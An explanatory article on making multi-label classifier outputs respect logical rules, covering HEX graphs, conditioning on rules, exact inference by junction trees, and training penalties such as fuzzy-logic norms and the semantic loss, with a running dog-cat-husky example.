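# Enforcing logical rules on classifier outputs, and whether it makes them more reliable

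## What does it mean for classifier outputs to be logically consistent?

A classifier is a program that assigns labels to an input, such as a photograph or an email. Many classifiers pick one label from a list, but a multi-label classifier gives a separate yes-or-no answer for each of several labels on the same input. It may be a single model or a set of models that different people built for different labels. Its outputs are logically consistent when they follow a given set of rules about how the labels relate. For example, if one rule is that every husky is a dog, then tagging a photograph "husky" but not "dog" is inconsistent, whatever the photograph shows.

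Such contradictions can arise wherever labels overlap. *An Agentic Framework for Neuro-Symbolic Programming* (2026), a paper on combining neural networks with logic, includes two everyday examples among its tasks. In one, news articles are sorted at three levels, so an article labelled "baseball" must also be labelled "sport" at the level above and "rec" (recreation) at the top. In the other, two spam filters process the same email and must not give opposite answers. Software that recommends combinations of medicines must never pair two drugs that are dangerous together. Konathala, Andolfi and Giunchiglia argue in *CASPER* (2026) that in such settings one violation invalidates the whole prediction, however accurate the model is on average. This is clearly true of prescriptions, but a stray "cat" tag in a photo library does less harm, so the value of consistency depends a good deal on how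 people use the labels.

### Scores, sigmoids and softmax

A neural network produces a raw number for each label, called a score or logit. A score can be any positive or negative number, and a higher score means stronger evidence for the label. For example, a network with three labels might give one photograph a score of 1 for dog, 0.5 for cat and 2 for husky. There are two common ways to turn these scores into probabilities.

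The sigmoid function converts each score separately:

σ(s) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

A score of 0 becomes 0.5, large positive scores approach 1 and large negative scores approach 0. In the example, dog gets 0.73, cat 0.62 and husky 0.88. These probabilities cannot all be right, though each is plausible alone. Every husky is a dog, so "husky" cannot be more probable than "dog". No animal is both a dog and a cat, so those two probabilities can add up to at most 1, but here they add up to 1.35.

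The softmax function converts all the scores together. It raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, so that the results always sum to 1:

softmax(sᵢ) = e^(sᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(sⱼ)

Softmax gives dog 0.23, cat 0.14 and husky 0.63. It suits problems where exactly one label can be correct, such as recognizing the digits 0 to 9. Here the probabilities must still sum to 1, so a higher score for husky lowers the probability of dog, even though a husky is a dog. Training the classifier on a picture of a husky therefore requires choosing one of two correct labels to count as wrong.

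*Large-Scale Object Classification using Label Relation Graphs* (Deng, Ding and colleagues, 2014) makes this argument with the labels husky, dog, puppy and cat. A husky is always a dog, may or may not be a puppy, and is never a cat. Softmax treats all four labels as mutually exclusive, so it can't label a picture as both husky and dog, while independent sigmoids permit any combination, including husky and cat. Deng and colleagues add that independent classifiers waste information during training. Many pictures on the internet carry only the label "dog", and a good model of dogs ought to help with huskies, but a separate husky classifier learns nothing from the dog classifier.

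To turn probabilities into yes-or-no answers, a designer sets a threshold and counts a label as present when its probability exceeds it. With the sigmoid outputs in the example, all three labels count as present at a threshold of 0.5, which makes the animal both a dog and a cat. At 0.7, only dog and husky are present, which is consistent. At 0.8, only husky is present, which makes the animal a husky but not a dog. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 therefore replaces one contradiction with another, and the answer at 0.7 is consistent only by luck.

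The trouble with the hierarchy goes away if the probabilities are consistent with it. *GHiML* (2026), a paper on labelling photographs of the sea floor, states the condition as p(parent) ≥ p(child). If this holds and both labels use the same threshold, the parent passes whenever the child does. For exclusive labels, the matching condition is p(dog) + p(cat) ≤ 1. This prevents both labels from counting as present at thresholds of 0.5 and above, but at a threshold of 0.3, two labels at 0.45 each would both count.

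### Rules as formulas

Propositional logic treats each label as a statement that is either true or false, and joins statements with the symbols ¬ ("not"), ∧ ("and"), ∨ ("or") and → ("implies").

A hierarchy rule makes one label imply another, as in husky → dog. The rule is false only when husky is true and dog is false. If the animal is not a husky, the rule holds whether or not it is a dog. An equivalent formula is ¬husky ∨ dog.

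An exclusion rule, such as ¬(dog ∧ cat), prevents two labels from both being true. It allows both to be false, as they are for a picture of a teapot. Some pairs of labels also need an "or" rule, which requires at least one of them to be true. For example, CAL500, a collection of songs with 174 labels, has one label for danceable songs and another for songs that are not danceable. *Constraint-aware Learning of Probabilistic Sequential Models for Multi-Label Classification* (Buleshnyi, Polova et al., 2025) points out that every song should have exactly one of the two, which takes both rules.

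An attribute rule links a class to a property: zebra → stripes, or stop sign → octagon. *CARE* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022), a system that connects separate classifiers through rules, uses all three types: panda → furry, dog → animal, and ¬(panda ∧ dolphin). An attribute rule has the same form as a hierarchy rule, but the label on the right names a property instead of a broader class. In CARE a separate classifier detects each property, so the rule connects two pieces of evidence about the same object. Attribute rules are also more likely to have exceptions. A husky is a dog by definition, but a stop sign that loses a corner in an accident is still a stop sign.

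Rules can involve more than two labels. *ROAD-R* (Giunchiglia, Stoian and colleagues, 2022) attaches 243 handwritten rules to a set of driving videos. Most are exclusion rules for pairs of labels, but one requires anything crossing the road to be a pedestrian or a cyclist, which has the form crossing → (pedestrian ∨ cyclist). The paper leaves out the rule that pedestrians cross at crossings, because pedestrians often cross elsewhere.

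A correlation between labels should not become a rule either. Suppose separate classifiers give a song a 60% probability of being "angry-aggressive" and a 55% probability of being "folk". Buleshnyi and colleagues use this example to show what modelling the labels jointly could add, since a joint model would give the combination quite a low probability. But aggressive folk songs are possible, so a rule against them would be false.

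### Legal assignments

An assignment gives each label a yes or no, and it is legal if it breaks no rule. The labels husky, dog and cat have 2³ = 8 possible assignments. Four of them are legal under the rules husky → dog and ¬(dog ∧ cat).

| dog | cat | husky | status | probability if the labels were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | legal | 0.012 |
| yes | no | no | legal | 0.033 |
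| no | yes | no | legal | 0.020 |
| yes | no | yes | legal | 0.243 |
| no | no | yes | breaks husky → dog | 0.089 |
| no | yes | yes | breaks husky → dog | 0.147 |
| yes | yes | no | breaks ¬(dog ∧ cat) | 0.054 |
| yes | yes | yes | breaks ¬(dog ∧ cat) | 0.401 |

No legal assignment contains both cat and husky, because a husky must be a dog and a dog cannot be a cat. This follows from the two rules together, although neither rule covers that pair directly.

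The last column gives the probability of each assignment if the three sigmoid outputs are treated as independent. It is the product of p for each label marked yes and 1 − p for each label marked no. For dog and husky without cat, this is 0.73 × 0.88 × 0.38, or about 0.24. The four legal assignments together have only 31% of the probability. The most probable assignment, at 40%, is the illegal one with all three labels.

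Adding the label "puppy" with the rule puppy → dog doubles the number of assignments to 16 and raises the number of legal ones to six: no labels, cat alone, and dog with or without husky and with or without puppy. As the list grows, the legal share can become tiny. The driving videos have 41 labels, which allow about 2.2 trillion assignments. Giunchiglia and colleagues counted 4,985,868 that satisfy all 243 rules, or about one in 441,000. So it is perhaps less surprising that the networks they tested broke at least one rule in more than 90% of predictions.

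A cautious classifier isn't necessarily consistent either. Answering "no" to every label is allowed in the dog and cat example, but it breaks two rules in the driving videos. Every detected object must be some kind of agent, such as a car or a traffic light, and every agent except a traffic light must have a location.

### Checking rules and enforcing them

To check an assignment, a program substitutes the answers into each formula and sees whether any formula is false. This takes little computation and doesn't change the outputs. For the answer "dog, cat and husky", the check shows that ¬(dog ∧ cat) is broken, but not which label is wrong. Removing "cat" would satisfy the rules, and so would removing both "dog" and "husky". A designer can use the failed check as a warning, for instance by sending the photograph to a person.

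Enforcement changes the classifier's outputs, and it can be soft or hard. Soft enforcement discourages violations during training, usually with a penalty, so the trained network breaks the rules less often but isn't guaranteed to always follow them. Hard enforcement uses an output layer or an inference step to make violations impossible, so even absurd scores lead to an assignment that satisfies the rules. *DisjunctiveNet* (2026) uses "soft" and "hard" for methods that impose numerical constraints on networks, and the terms apply equally well to logical rules.

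The choice depends partly on who controls the model. Giunchiglia and colleagues observe that a company can add a correcting step after a finished classifier, even if it cannot examine the classifier's internals. Soft enforcement requires access to training, but it lets the network learn from the rules, which a later correction cannot do. Buleshnyi and colleagues, for example, use the rules to train on unlabelled inputs, where the right answer is unknown but must satisfy the rules, which narrows the possibilities. The two approaches can also be combined, with rules used in training and a final step that guarantees the outputs satisfy them.

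### Four meanings of "reliable"

"Reliable" may refer to any of four properties of a classifier: consistency with the rules, accuracy on ordinary inputs, accuracy on corrupted or shifted inputs, or resistance to deliberate attack. A method can improve one without changing the others.

Consistency is most easily confused with accuracy. An answer that breaks the rules can still get more labels right than one that follows them. If the photograph shows a husky, the answer "cat" alone is consistent but wrong on all three labels, while "dog, cat and husky" is inconsistent but wrong only on "cat". Giunchiglia and colleagues similarly found that, on the driving videos, one network detected road events more accurately than another but also broke more rules.

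If the rules are true, the correct assignment satisfies them, so an output that breaks a rule must contain at least one mistake. An output that satisfies every rule can still contain mistakes. The rules also have to be true of the data as people labelled it. Giunchiglia and colleagues dropped a rule that nothing can move towards the camera car and away from it at once, because some mistaken human labels violated it. *Machine Learning with Requirements* (2023) mentions vehicles in the same data that are labelled as both incoming and outgoing. A classifier that obeyed the rule would lose marks on those examples even if its output was correct.

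*Deep Learning with Logical Constraints*, a survey by Giunchiglia, Stoian and Lukasiewicz (2022), also treats guaranteed compliance and better performance as separate reasons for adding rules, and lists learning from less data as another.

Accuracy on corrupted or shifted inputs concerns conditions that differ from those in training, such as fog, blur, a cheaper camera, or a country with different road signs. Nobody chooses these conditions to cause errors, whereas an adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often slightly, to make a classifier err. For a classifier f and an input x with true label y, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, define an adversarial example as an altered input x′ for which the distance ‖x′ − x‖ is small and f(x′) ≠ y. In a targeted attack, f(x′) must equal a particular wrong label. Attackers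 usually change the input in many small steps, each in the direction that most increases the classifier's error, while keeping the total change within a limit. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), distinguishes white-box attackers, who know the system fully, from black-box attackers, who know little or nothing about its workings and may only be able to submit inputs and see the results.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) describes an adaptive attack as one designed after the defence is complete and with knowledge of how it works. Researchers insist on such attacks because defences have often looked stronger than they were under weaker tests. Tramèr and colleagues examined thirteen published defences, nearly all of which their designers had already tested against some form of adaptive attack, and got past every one. When the defence consists of logical rules,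 an adaptive attacker also knows the rules and can aim for an output that is wrong but satisfies them. For the photograph of the husky, that output is the single label "cat".

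## How can hierarchy and exclusion rules be built into a probability model?

If the three sigmoid outputs for dog, cat and husky are independent, 69% of the probability falls on assignments that break a rule. One remedy is to give those assignments zero probability and divide all the probability among the legal ones. Deng and colleagues proposed a model that does this. It takes the scores from any network and a graph of the rules, and outputs probabilities that always respect those rules.

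### The HEX graph

A HEX graph (for "hierarchy and exclusion") has one node for each label and two types of edge. A hierarchy edge is an arrow from a broader label to a narrower one, such as from dog to husky. The formula husky → dog expresses the same rule with the arrow reversed. An exclusion edge is an undirected line between two labels that cannot both apply, such as dog and cat. The arrows must not form a loop, and no label can exclude itself.

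Each label can also be seen as the set of objects it applies to. A hierarchy edge means that one set contains the other, and an exclusion edge means that the two sets have nothing in common. Two labels with no edge between them, such as husky and puppy, normally overlap, so either can be "yes" without the other. But some pairs need no edge because other edges already imply how they relate. For example, cat and husky exclude each other because every husky is a dog and no dog is a cat.

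Labels with the same parent do not always exclude each other, so exclusions need their own edges. In WordNet, a database of English words arranged by meaning, "child", "male" and "female" are all directly under "person", but a child can be male.

Every edge in a HEX graph rules out a combination that contains at least one "yes", so answering "no" to every label is always legal. A HEX graph therefore cannot require that at least one of several labels holds. Ding, Deng and colleagues (2015) point out this limit in *Probabilistic Label Relation Graphs with Ising Models*, which extends the model to rules with exceptions. For example, a HEX graph can stop the labels "danceable" and "not danceable" from both applying to a song, but it cannot require one of them to apply. It also cannot express the driving rule that anything crossing the road is a pedestrian or a cyclist, which involves three labels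 at once.

### Labels that can never be "yes"

A designer can draw edges that conflict. WordNet puts "dog" under both "domestic animal" and "canine". If the designer added an exclusion edge between those two broader labels, no photograph could be labeled "dog", because that label requires both of the others and the exclusion edge forbids having both.

Deng and colleagues call a graph consistent if every label is "yes" in at least one legal assignment and "no" in at least one. Consistency is a property of the rules, whether or not a classifier's outputs obey them. To test for it, a program groups each label with its ancestors, meaning all the labels above it in the hierarchy. The graph is consistent exactly when no group contains two labels joined by an exclusion edge.

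The test works because a "yes" for the label would force a "yes" at both ends of any such edge, which is illegal. If no such edge exists, the program can set the label and its ancestors to "yes" and everything else to "no". This breaks no exclusion edge, because no two of the "yes" labels exclude each other, and no hierarchy edge, because all the ancestors of every "yes" label are also "yes". The label can always be "no", because setting every label to "no" is legal. The test therefore doesn't require a list of the legal assignments, which could be enormous.

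Deng and colleagues also used the test to create rules for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Its 1,000 classes have another 820 broader labels above them in WordNet, which lists which labels contain which, but not which exclude each other. So the researchers added an exclusion edge between every pair of labels unless it would make the graph inconsistent. Two labels therefore exclude each other unless one contains the other or some narrower label belongs to both. This assumption could create false rules wherever two labels overlap in reality but the hierarchy has no narrower label that belongs to both.

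### From scores to probabilities

The model is a conditional random field, a type of probability model for many labels at once. As Sutton and McCallum (2010), in *An Introduction to Conditional Random Fields*, explain, such a model multiplies together factors that each involve only a few labels, then divides by a total so that the probabilities sum to 1. The total is called the partition function and written Z. In a HEX model, there is one factor for each label and one for each edge:

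weight(y) = ∏ᵢ e^(sᵢyᵢ) × ∏ [hierarchy edge respected] × ∏ [exclusion edge respected]

P(y | x) = weight(y) / Z(x), where Z(x) is the sum of the weights of all assignments

Here x is the input, sᵢ is the score for label i, and yᵢ is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". Each bracket equals 1 if the assignment respects the edge and 0 if it doesn't, so a single broken rule makes the whole product zero. An assignment that breaks no rules has a weight of e raised to the sum of the scores of its "yes" labels.

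In the running example, the scores are 1 for dog, 0.5 for cat and 2 for husky. There are four legal assignments:

| labels marked "yes" | sum of scores | weight | probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 1.000 | 0.04 |
| dog | 1 | 2.718 | 0.11 |
| cat | 0.5 | 1.649 | 0.06 |
| dog and husky | 3 | 20.086 | 0.79 |

The weights add up to 25.45. A label's probability is the total weight of the assignments that contain it, divided by 25.45. This gives 0.90 for dog, 0.79 for husky and 0.06 for cat, compared with 0.73, 0.88 and 0.62 from the separate sigmoids. The probability of dog rises because the strong score for husky now counts as evidence for a dog, and the probability of cat drops to near zero.

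These probabilities satisfy both conditions from the previous section. Every legal assignment that contains husky also contains dog, so dog is at least as probable as husky. No legal assignment contains both dog and cat, so their probabilities cannot add up to more than 1. Counting every label with a probability above 0.5 as present therefore gives a legal assignment under any HEX graph.

Another option is to choose the single most probable assignment, which is also legal but can differ from the one that thresholding gives. Suppose dog has a score of 0 and three mutually exclusive breeds have a score of 1 each. Dog then has a probability of 0.90 and each breed 0.27. A threshold of 0.5 gives "dog" alone, but the three assignments tied for most probable each include a breed.

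The score for a broad label affects the probabilities of all the narrower labels below it. If the score for dog fell from 1 to −1, the probability of husky would fall from 0.79 to 0.47, while a separate sigmoid for husky would leave it at 0.88. The model can also handle a breed missing from its list, because the rules allow "dog" with no breed. But the scores are its only evidence about the photograph. If the network mistakenly gave cat a score of 4, the model would assign probabilities of 0.70 to cat and 0.29 to dog, which follow the rules but favor the wrong label.

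### The same result from independent sigmoids

A simpler procedure gives the same probabilities. It treats the sigmoid outputs as independent, discards the illegal assignments, and rescales the probabilities of the rest to sum to 1. This is called conditioning on the rules.

To see why the two agree, note that the sigmoid gives a "yes" the probability e^s / (1 + e^s) and a "no" the probability 1 / (1 + e^s). Multiplying these across labels gives

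P(y) = ∏ᵢ e^(sᵢyᵢ) / ∏ᵢ (1 + e^(sᵢ))

The numerator is the weight of a legal assignment in the HEX model. The denominator is 82.62 for every assignment, so it cancels when the probabilities are rescaled. Dog and husky without cat had an independent probability of 0.243, and all the legal assignments together had 0.308, so the rescaled probability is 0.243/0.308 = 0.79, as before.

Ledaguenel, Hudelot and Khouadjia (2024), in *Improving Neural-based Classification with Logical Background Knowledge*, define this conditioning for any rules in propositional logic, and credit Deng and colleagues with introducing it for hierarchies. Conditioning preserves the relative odds of legal assignments, so "dog and husky" is 7.4 times as probable as "dog" alone both before and after it. For a given input, the only connections between labels come from the rules, so only the scores can reflect the fact that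 angry folk songs are rare but possible.

Two standard classifiers are special cases. With no edges at all, every assignment is legal and the model reduces to separate sigmoids, also known as independent logistic regression. With an exclusion edge between every pair of labels and no hierarchy edges, it becomes almost the same as softmax:

P(yᵢ = 1) = e^(sᵢ) / (1 + Σⱼ e^(sⱼ))

The extra 1 is the weight of "none of the above". If dog, cat and husky all excluded one another, the example scores would give them probabilities of 0.21, 0.13 and 0.58, leaving 0.08 for none of them, whereas ordinary softmax gave 0.23, 0.14 and 0.63. Deng and colleagues note that adding the same large constant to every score makes the difference vanish, and they found that the difference had no noticeable effect in their experiments.

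### Learning from labels at different levels

When a photograph of a husky carries only the label "dog", the missing label "husky" is not a "no", since whoever labelled the picture may simply not have known or cared about the breed. The HEX model deals with this by adding up the probabilities of all the legal assignments that agree with the labels it has. Training then raises that sum, by minimizing the loss

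loss = −log Σ P(y | x), summed over every y that matches the observed labels

For a picture labelled "dog", the sum covers "dog" alone and "dog and husky", which together have a probability of 0.90. For a picture labelled "husky", it covers only "dog and husky", which has a probability of 0.79. The second picture doesn't need the label "dog" as well, because the hierarchy rule implies it. If someone recorded that the dog in the first picture is not a husky, only "dog" alone would remain in the sum, with a probability of 0.11, and training would change the scores much more.

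In Ding and colleagues' model, training changes each score in proportion to the label's probability once the observed labels are fixed, minus its probability before. Fixing "dog" as "yes" raises the probability of dog from 0.90 to 1 and husky from 0.79 to 0.88, and lowers cat from 0.06 to 0. Training on this picture therefore raises the scores for dog and husky and lowers the score for cat. Softmax would treat the same picture as evidence against husky and lower its score, with a gradient of magnitude 0.63.

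When the graph contains many breeds, the upward push is divided among them according to the probability the model already gives each one. A picture of a beagle labelled only "dog" can therefore raise the score of the wrong breed. Deng and colleagues suspect that this happened in their most extreme test, where only about ten pictures per class kept their specific label. The model did better than softmax when more pictures kept theirs. The survey by Giunchiglia and colleagues describes researchers who relied on the same mechanism in HEX graphs to help a classifier distinguish very similar classes, such as bird species. They added broader classes and collected many outside images labelled only with those.

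### Computing the probabilities exactly

With three labels, Z has only four nonzero terms. The 1,820 labels of the ImageNet hierarchy have 2¹⁸²⁰ possible assignments, too many to check one by one. Sutton and McCallum note that computing Z is intractable for conditional random fields in general.

The sum can be easier to compute for a HEX graph in two cases. When most labels exclude one another, few assignments are legal, so the sum has few terms. When labels have few edges between them, the sum splits into small parts that a program can compute separately. The algorithm by Deng and colleagues takes advantage of both cases by using two versions of the same graph.

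The algorithm begins by finding redundant edges, which make no difference to the set of legal assignments. A hierarchy edge is redundant if another chain of arrows connects the same two labels. An arrow from animal to husky is redundant, for example, if arrows already run from animal to dog and from dog to husky. An exclusion edge is redundant if another exclusion edge already separates the two labels or their ancestors. An edge between cat and husky is redundant because cat and dog already exclude each other. Removing every redundant edge gives the sparse version of the graph, and adding every possible one gives the dense version. In the running example, the sparse graph has two edges and the dense graph has a third, between cat and husky. Deng and colleagues proved that a consistent graph has exactly one sparse and one dense version, whatever order the program removes or adds edges in.

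The dense graph makes it easy to list legal assignments. The program picks any label and tries both answers:

- If the label is "yes", its ancestors must be "yes" and the labels it excludes must be "no". Only its descendants and the labels it overlaps with remain open.
- If the label is "no", its descendants must be "no", and everything else remains open.

The program then repeats the procedure on the open labels. If it starts from dog, a "yes" rules out cat and leaves husky open, which gives two assignments. A "no" rules out husky and leaves cat open, which gives two more. The sparse graph would not work here because, if the program started from husky with a "yes", it would find no edge to cat, leave cat open, and list the illegal assignment in which all three labels are "yes".

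The number of legal assignments depends on how much the labels overlap. Let n be the number of labels, and let Ω be the largest number of other labels that any one label overlaps with in the dense graph. The number of legal assignments is then at most

(n − Ω + 1) × 2^Ω

For dog, cat and husky, nothing overlaps, so Ω = 0 and the limit is 4, which is the true number of legal assignments. Adding puppy, which overlaps with husky, makes Ω = 1 and raises the limit to 8, while the true number is 6. Any hierarchy of n labels has n + 1 legal assignments if each label has at most one parent and labels exclude each other wherever possible. One assignment has no labels, and each of the others consists of one label and its ancestors.

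Listing every assignment becomes impractical when many labels overlap, so the algorithm builds a junction tree, which arranges the labels of the sparse graph into small, partly overlapping groups. Any two labels joined by an edge appear together in at least one group, and the algorithm passes subtotals from group to group.

The running example has two groups, {dog, husky} and {cat, dog}. In the first group, if dog is "yes", husky can be "no" with weight 1 or "yes" with weight e² = 7.389, for a subtotal of 8.389. If dog is "no", husky must be "no", and the subtotal is 1. The program carries both subtotals to the group {cat, dog}. There, "neither" has weight 1, "cat" has 1.649, and "dog" has 2.718 × 8.389 = 22.80. The total is 25.45, the same Z as before. A second pass in the opposite direction computes the remaining values needed for the probability of husky.

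The saving is tiny with three labels but grows quickly with more. If dog had 20 narrower labels that all overlapped, there would be over a million legal assignments, but the junction tree would need only 20 more two-label groups. Within each group, the program uses the dense graph to list only the legal assignments.

Deng and colleagues show that the time needed to pass the subtotals grows no faster than

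min(n × 2^w, n² × 2^Ω)

where w is the width of the junction tree, which is one less than the number of labels in its largest group. The algorithm is therefore fast if either w or Ω is small. This is a worst-case limit, and the actual time can be far below it. For example, one part of a graph may have many exclusions and another part many overlaps. That makes both w and Ω large, but the algorithm handles each part by the method that suits it.

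### How much it costs

Most of this work depends only on the rules, so a program does it once in advance and then only has to pass the subtotals again for each photograph. Deng and colleagues counted the additions and multiplications this repeated step takes and compared them with softmax for the same number of labels. The ImageNet hierarchy needed 6 times as many as softmax, and a graph of 50 animals and 85 attributes, such as "stripes", needed 294 times as many.

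They call the added computation negligible in both cases, because softmax is a very small part of the total. Softmax takes a few operations per label, whereas computing one label's score from the network's features takes thousands, since there were 4,096 features for ImageNet and 8,000 for the animals. If softmax counts as one operation per label, the rules add about 0.15% to the computation of the scores for ImageNet and about 4% for the animals. Counting the earlier layers of a deep network makes the share smaller still. These figures count operations, and running time also depends on how well the hardware handles them. However, Ledaguenel and colleagues wrote their own version of the algorithm and found no significant slowdown compared with running the network alone.

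The animal graph is a good test because simpler methods would fail on it. The attributes have no edges between them, so there are at least 2⁸⁵ legal assignments, too many to list. The 50 animals all exclude one another, so a junction tree has to keep them in one group. An ordinary program would go through 2⁵⁰ combinations for that group. But at most one animal can be "yes", and each animal determines every attribute. A group of all the animals and one attribute therefore has only 52 legal assignments, one for each animal and two for no animal (with or without the attribute).

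Some HEX graphs are harder to compute with. In *A Complexity Map of Probabilistic Reasoning for Neurosymbolic Classification Techniques*, Ledaguenel, Hudelot and Khouadjia (2024) worked out which sets of rules allow fast exact computation. In the table, "hard" means no method is fast on every graph of that kind, assuming P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists do.

| rules | most probable assignment | exact probabilities |
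|---|---|---|
| hierarchy with at most one parent per label, no exclusions | fast | fast |
| the same hierarchy, with exclusions wherever possible | fast | fast |
| hierarchy with several parents allowed, no exclusions | fast | hard |
| any HEX graph | hard | hard |

Deng and colleagues expect real graphs to be among the easy ones. They argue that two labels picked at random from a dictionary will most likely exclude each other, or one will contain the other, when applied to the same object. This is plausible for kinds of object, such as dogs and teapots, but less so for properties such as "furry", "yellow" and "large", which combine freely. Still, the animal graph shows that even 85 properties can be manageable if the rules have a helpful structure.

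Ding and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the original model, describe its algorithm as specialized and rather complex, but some designers can do without it. *PrISM-IQA* (Zhai, He and colleagues, 2026) uses a HEX graph to diagnose faults in smartphone photographs, such as noise or too much brightness. It grades each fault as absent, minor, severe or critical, and turns the grades into yes-or-no labels such as "worse than minor" and "worse than absent", linked by hierarchy edges. Exclusion edges prevent a picture from being labeled both too bright and too dark. Because few of the faults are related, the graph splits into separate pieces, and the program computes exact probabilities for each one.

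## How can a network be trained to respect rules?

A HEX graph corrects the probabilities after the network has produced its scores. Soft enforcement instead adds a penalty for broken rules to the ordinary training loss, which measures mistakes on labelled examples:

total loss = ordinary loss + w × rule penalty

The weight w determines how much the rules count relative to the labels. The penalty applies only during training, so it doesn't slow down predictions.

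The penalty depends on the outputs and the rules but not on the correct labels, so it also works on unlabelled photographs. If a network gives an unlabelled photograph probabilities of 0.73 for dog and 0.62 for cat, at least one of them is too high whatever the animal is, because the exclusion rule doesn't allow both labels. The HEX model can't learn from such a photograph. Every legal assignment agrees with an empty list of labels, so the probabilities in its loss add up to 1 and the loss is 0.

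Training changes a network in small steps, so the penalty for breaking a rule has to vary gradually with the network's outputs. A logical formula is either true or false, so the designer has to turn it into a number that varies gradually.

### Fuzzy logic

Fuzzy logic allows a statement to be partly true, with a truth value between 0 and 1. A label's truth value is its sigmoid output, and "not a" has the value 1 − a. The designer chooses a function called a triangular norm, or t-norm, to compute the truth value of "a and b". A t-norm matches ordinary logic when both values are 0 or 1 and never decreases when either value rises. The product norm, for example, multiplies the two values.

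In the running example, the hierarchy rule husky → dog forbids "husky and not dog", and the exclusion rule forbids "dog and cat". The truth value of each forbidden pair can therefore serve as the penalty. With the product norm, the penalty is 0.88 × 0.27 = 0.24 for the hierarchy rule and 0.73 × 0.62, or 0.46 before the probabilities are rounded, for the exclusion rule.

The table compares the product norm with two other common choices. The last column adds the gradients of both penalties. A plus sign means training raises the probability, and a larger number means a stronger push.

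| norm | value of "a and b" | penalty for husky → dog | penalty for ¬(dog ∧ cat) | push on dog / cat / husky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| product | a × b | 0.24 | 0.46 | +0.26 / −0.73 / −0.27 |
| Gödel | min(a, b) | 0.27 | 0.62 | +1 / −1 / 0 |
| Łukasiewicz | max(a + b − 1, 0) | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0 / −1 / −1 |

The Łukasiewicz penalties measure how far the outputs are from the two conditions for consistent probabilities. The output for husky exceeds the output for dog by 0.15, and the outputs for dog and cat sum to 0.35 more than 1. Once the outputs meet a condition, its penalty and gradient are 0. In this example, the hierarchy rule pushes the dog output up as hard as the exclusion rule pushes it down, so it doesn't change.

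The Gödel norm changes only one label per rule, which can make it erratic. *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators* (van Krieken, Acar and van Harmelen, 2020) gives a formula for which the Gödel gradient raises a value of 0.501 but lowers a value of 0.499. The product norm changes both labels in a pair, each in proportion to the other's value. For instance, dog is more probable than cat, so the exclusion rule lowers cat more than dog.

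The norm also matters when a program combines a rule's truth values over many photographs. The Gödel norm keeps only the worst violation. For the rule that ravens are black, that may be a genuine exception, such as a raven covered in red paint. The Łukasiewicz norm has a gradient only if nearly all the values are close to 1. Van Krieken and colleagues show that this happens for 1/n! of all possible combinations of n values, or about one in 3.6 million for ten photographs. The product norm avoids both problems if the program adds the logarithms of the truth values.

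### Satisfying a rule by switching off its premise

An implication holds whenever its premise is false. A network can therefore remove the penalty for husky → dog by lowering its output for husky to 0, even if the photograph shows a husky. In the running example, answering "no" to every label removes both penalties. The ordinary loss discourages this on labelled photographs, but the rules don't discourage it on unlabelled ones.

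Lowering confidence in the premise is often the right correction, however. Suppose a network labels an object as a raven but not as black. The color may be wrong, but most objects that aren't black aren't ravens either, so the raven label is more likely to be wrong. However, training can change both labels at once. Van Krieken and colleagues describe a case in which the network starts with 0.6 for raven and 0.5 for black. The product norm could move these to 0.3 and 1, which makes black certain because of a raven label that has itself become unlikely.

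They tested this on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with labels on only 1% of the training pictures. The rules concerned pairs of pictures. For example, if two pictures show the same digit and one is a zero, the other must be a zero too. Without rules, the network got 95.2% of test digits right. With rules, it got 96.5% right using the product norm, 95.3% using the Gödel norm and 94.9% using the Łukasiewicz norm.

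With the product norm, only 8% of the total gradient went to the rules' conclusions, and the rest went to lowering the truth values of their premises. Of the gradient on conclusions, 72% was in the right direction, compared with about 10% for random guessing. For premises, it was 99%, but guessing would do about as well because most premises are false. The small share that went to conclusions may therefore have been more informative.

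The Gödel implication, a different definition of implication, prevents the empty solution. It counts a rule as fully true if the conclusion is at least as probable as the premise, and otherwise gives the rule the conclusion's truth value. Its gradient never changes the premise's probability. But it raises the conclusion's probability even when the premise has a probability of only 0.1, and only 11% of its gradient on conclusions was in the right direction. The network's accuracy was 95.0%, slightly lower than without rules.

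### Equivalent rules with different penalties

Giunchiglia and colleagues note in their survey that the same constraint can be written in many equivalent forms. In fuzzy logic, the choice of form can change the penalty. With the product norm, the two penalties in the running example add up to 0.69. Adding the implied rule ¬(cat ∧ husky) leaves the legal assignments unchanged, but it raises the total penalty by 0.62 × 0.88 = 0.55, to 1.24, and pushes cat and husky down harder.

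Sometimes the wording of a rule makes the penalty useless. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, tried two fuzzy versions of the rule that exactly one of ten labels holds. One version had a truth value of 1 whatever the network's outputs were. The other stayed within 0.01 of 1, and tuning did not produce a useful training signal.

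### The semantic loss

The semantic loss, which Xu and colleagues introduced, avoids this problem by using the legal assignments themselves. It treats the sigmoid outputs as independent, adds up the probabilities of all the legal assignments, and takes minus the logarithm:

semantic loss = −log Σ ∏ᵢ (pᵢ if yᵢ is "yes", 1 − pᵢ if yᵢ is "no"), summed over every legal assignment y

In the running example, the four legal assignments have a total probability of 0.308, so the loss is −log 0.308 = 1.18. If all the probability were on legal assignments, the loss would be 0.

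Adding the rule ¬(cat ∧ husky) leaves the semantic loss at 1.18, because it removes no legal assignment. Rewording the rules without changing their meaning also leaves the loss unchanged. Xu and colleagues derive the formula from a few requirements. One is that a stricter rule must never have a lower loss, so two equivalent rules, each at least as strict as the other, must have equal losses. Another is that a rule fixing a single label must give the same loss as an ordinary training label, up to a constant factor. They prove that only this formula and its multiples meet all the requirements.

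For each score, the gradient of the semantic loss equals the sigmoid probability minus the probability the HEX model gives after conditioning on the rules. Conditioning raises the probability of dog from 0.73 to 0.90, so training pushes the dog score up with a gradient of size 0.17. It pushes the cat score down with a gradient of size 0.56 and the husky score down with one of size 0.09. Conditioning makes these corrections for every photograph, whereas the semantic loss trains the network so that its probabilities need less correction.

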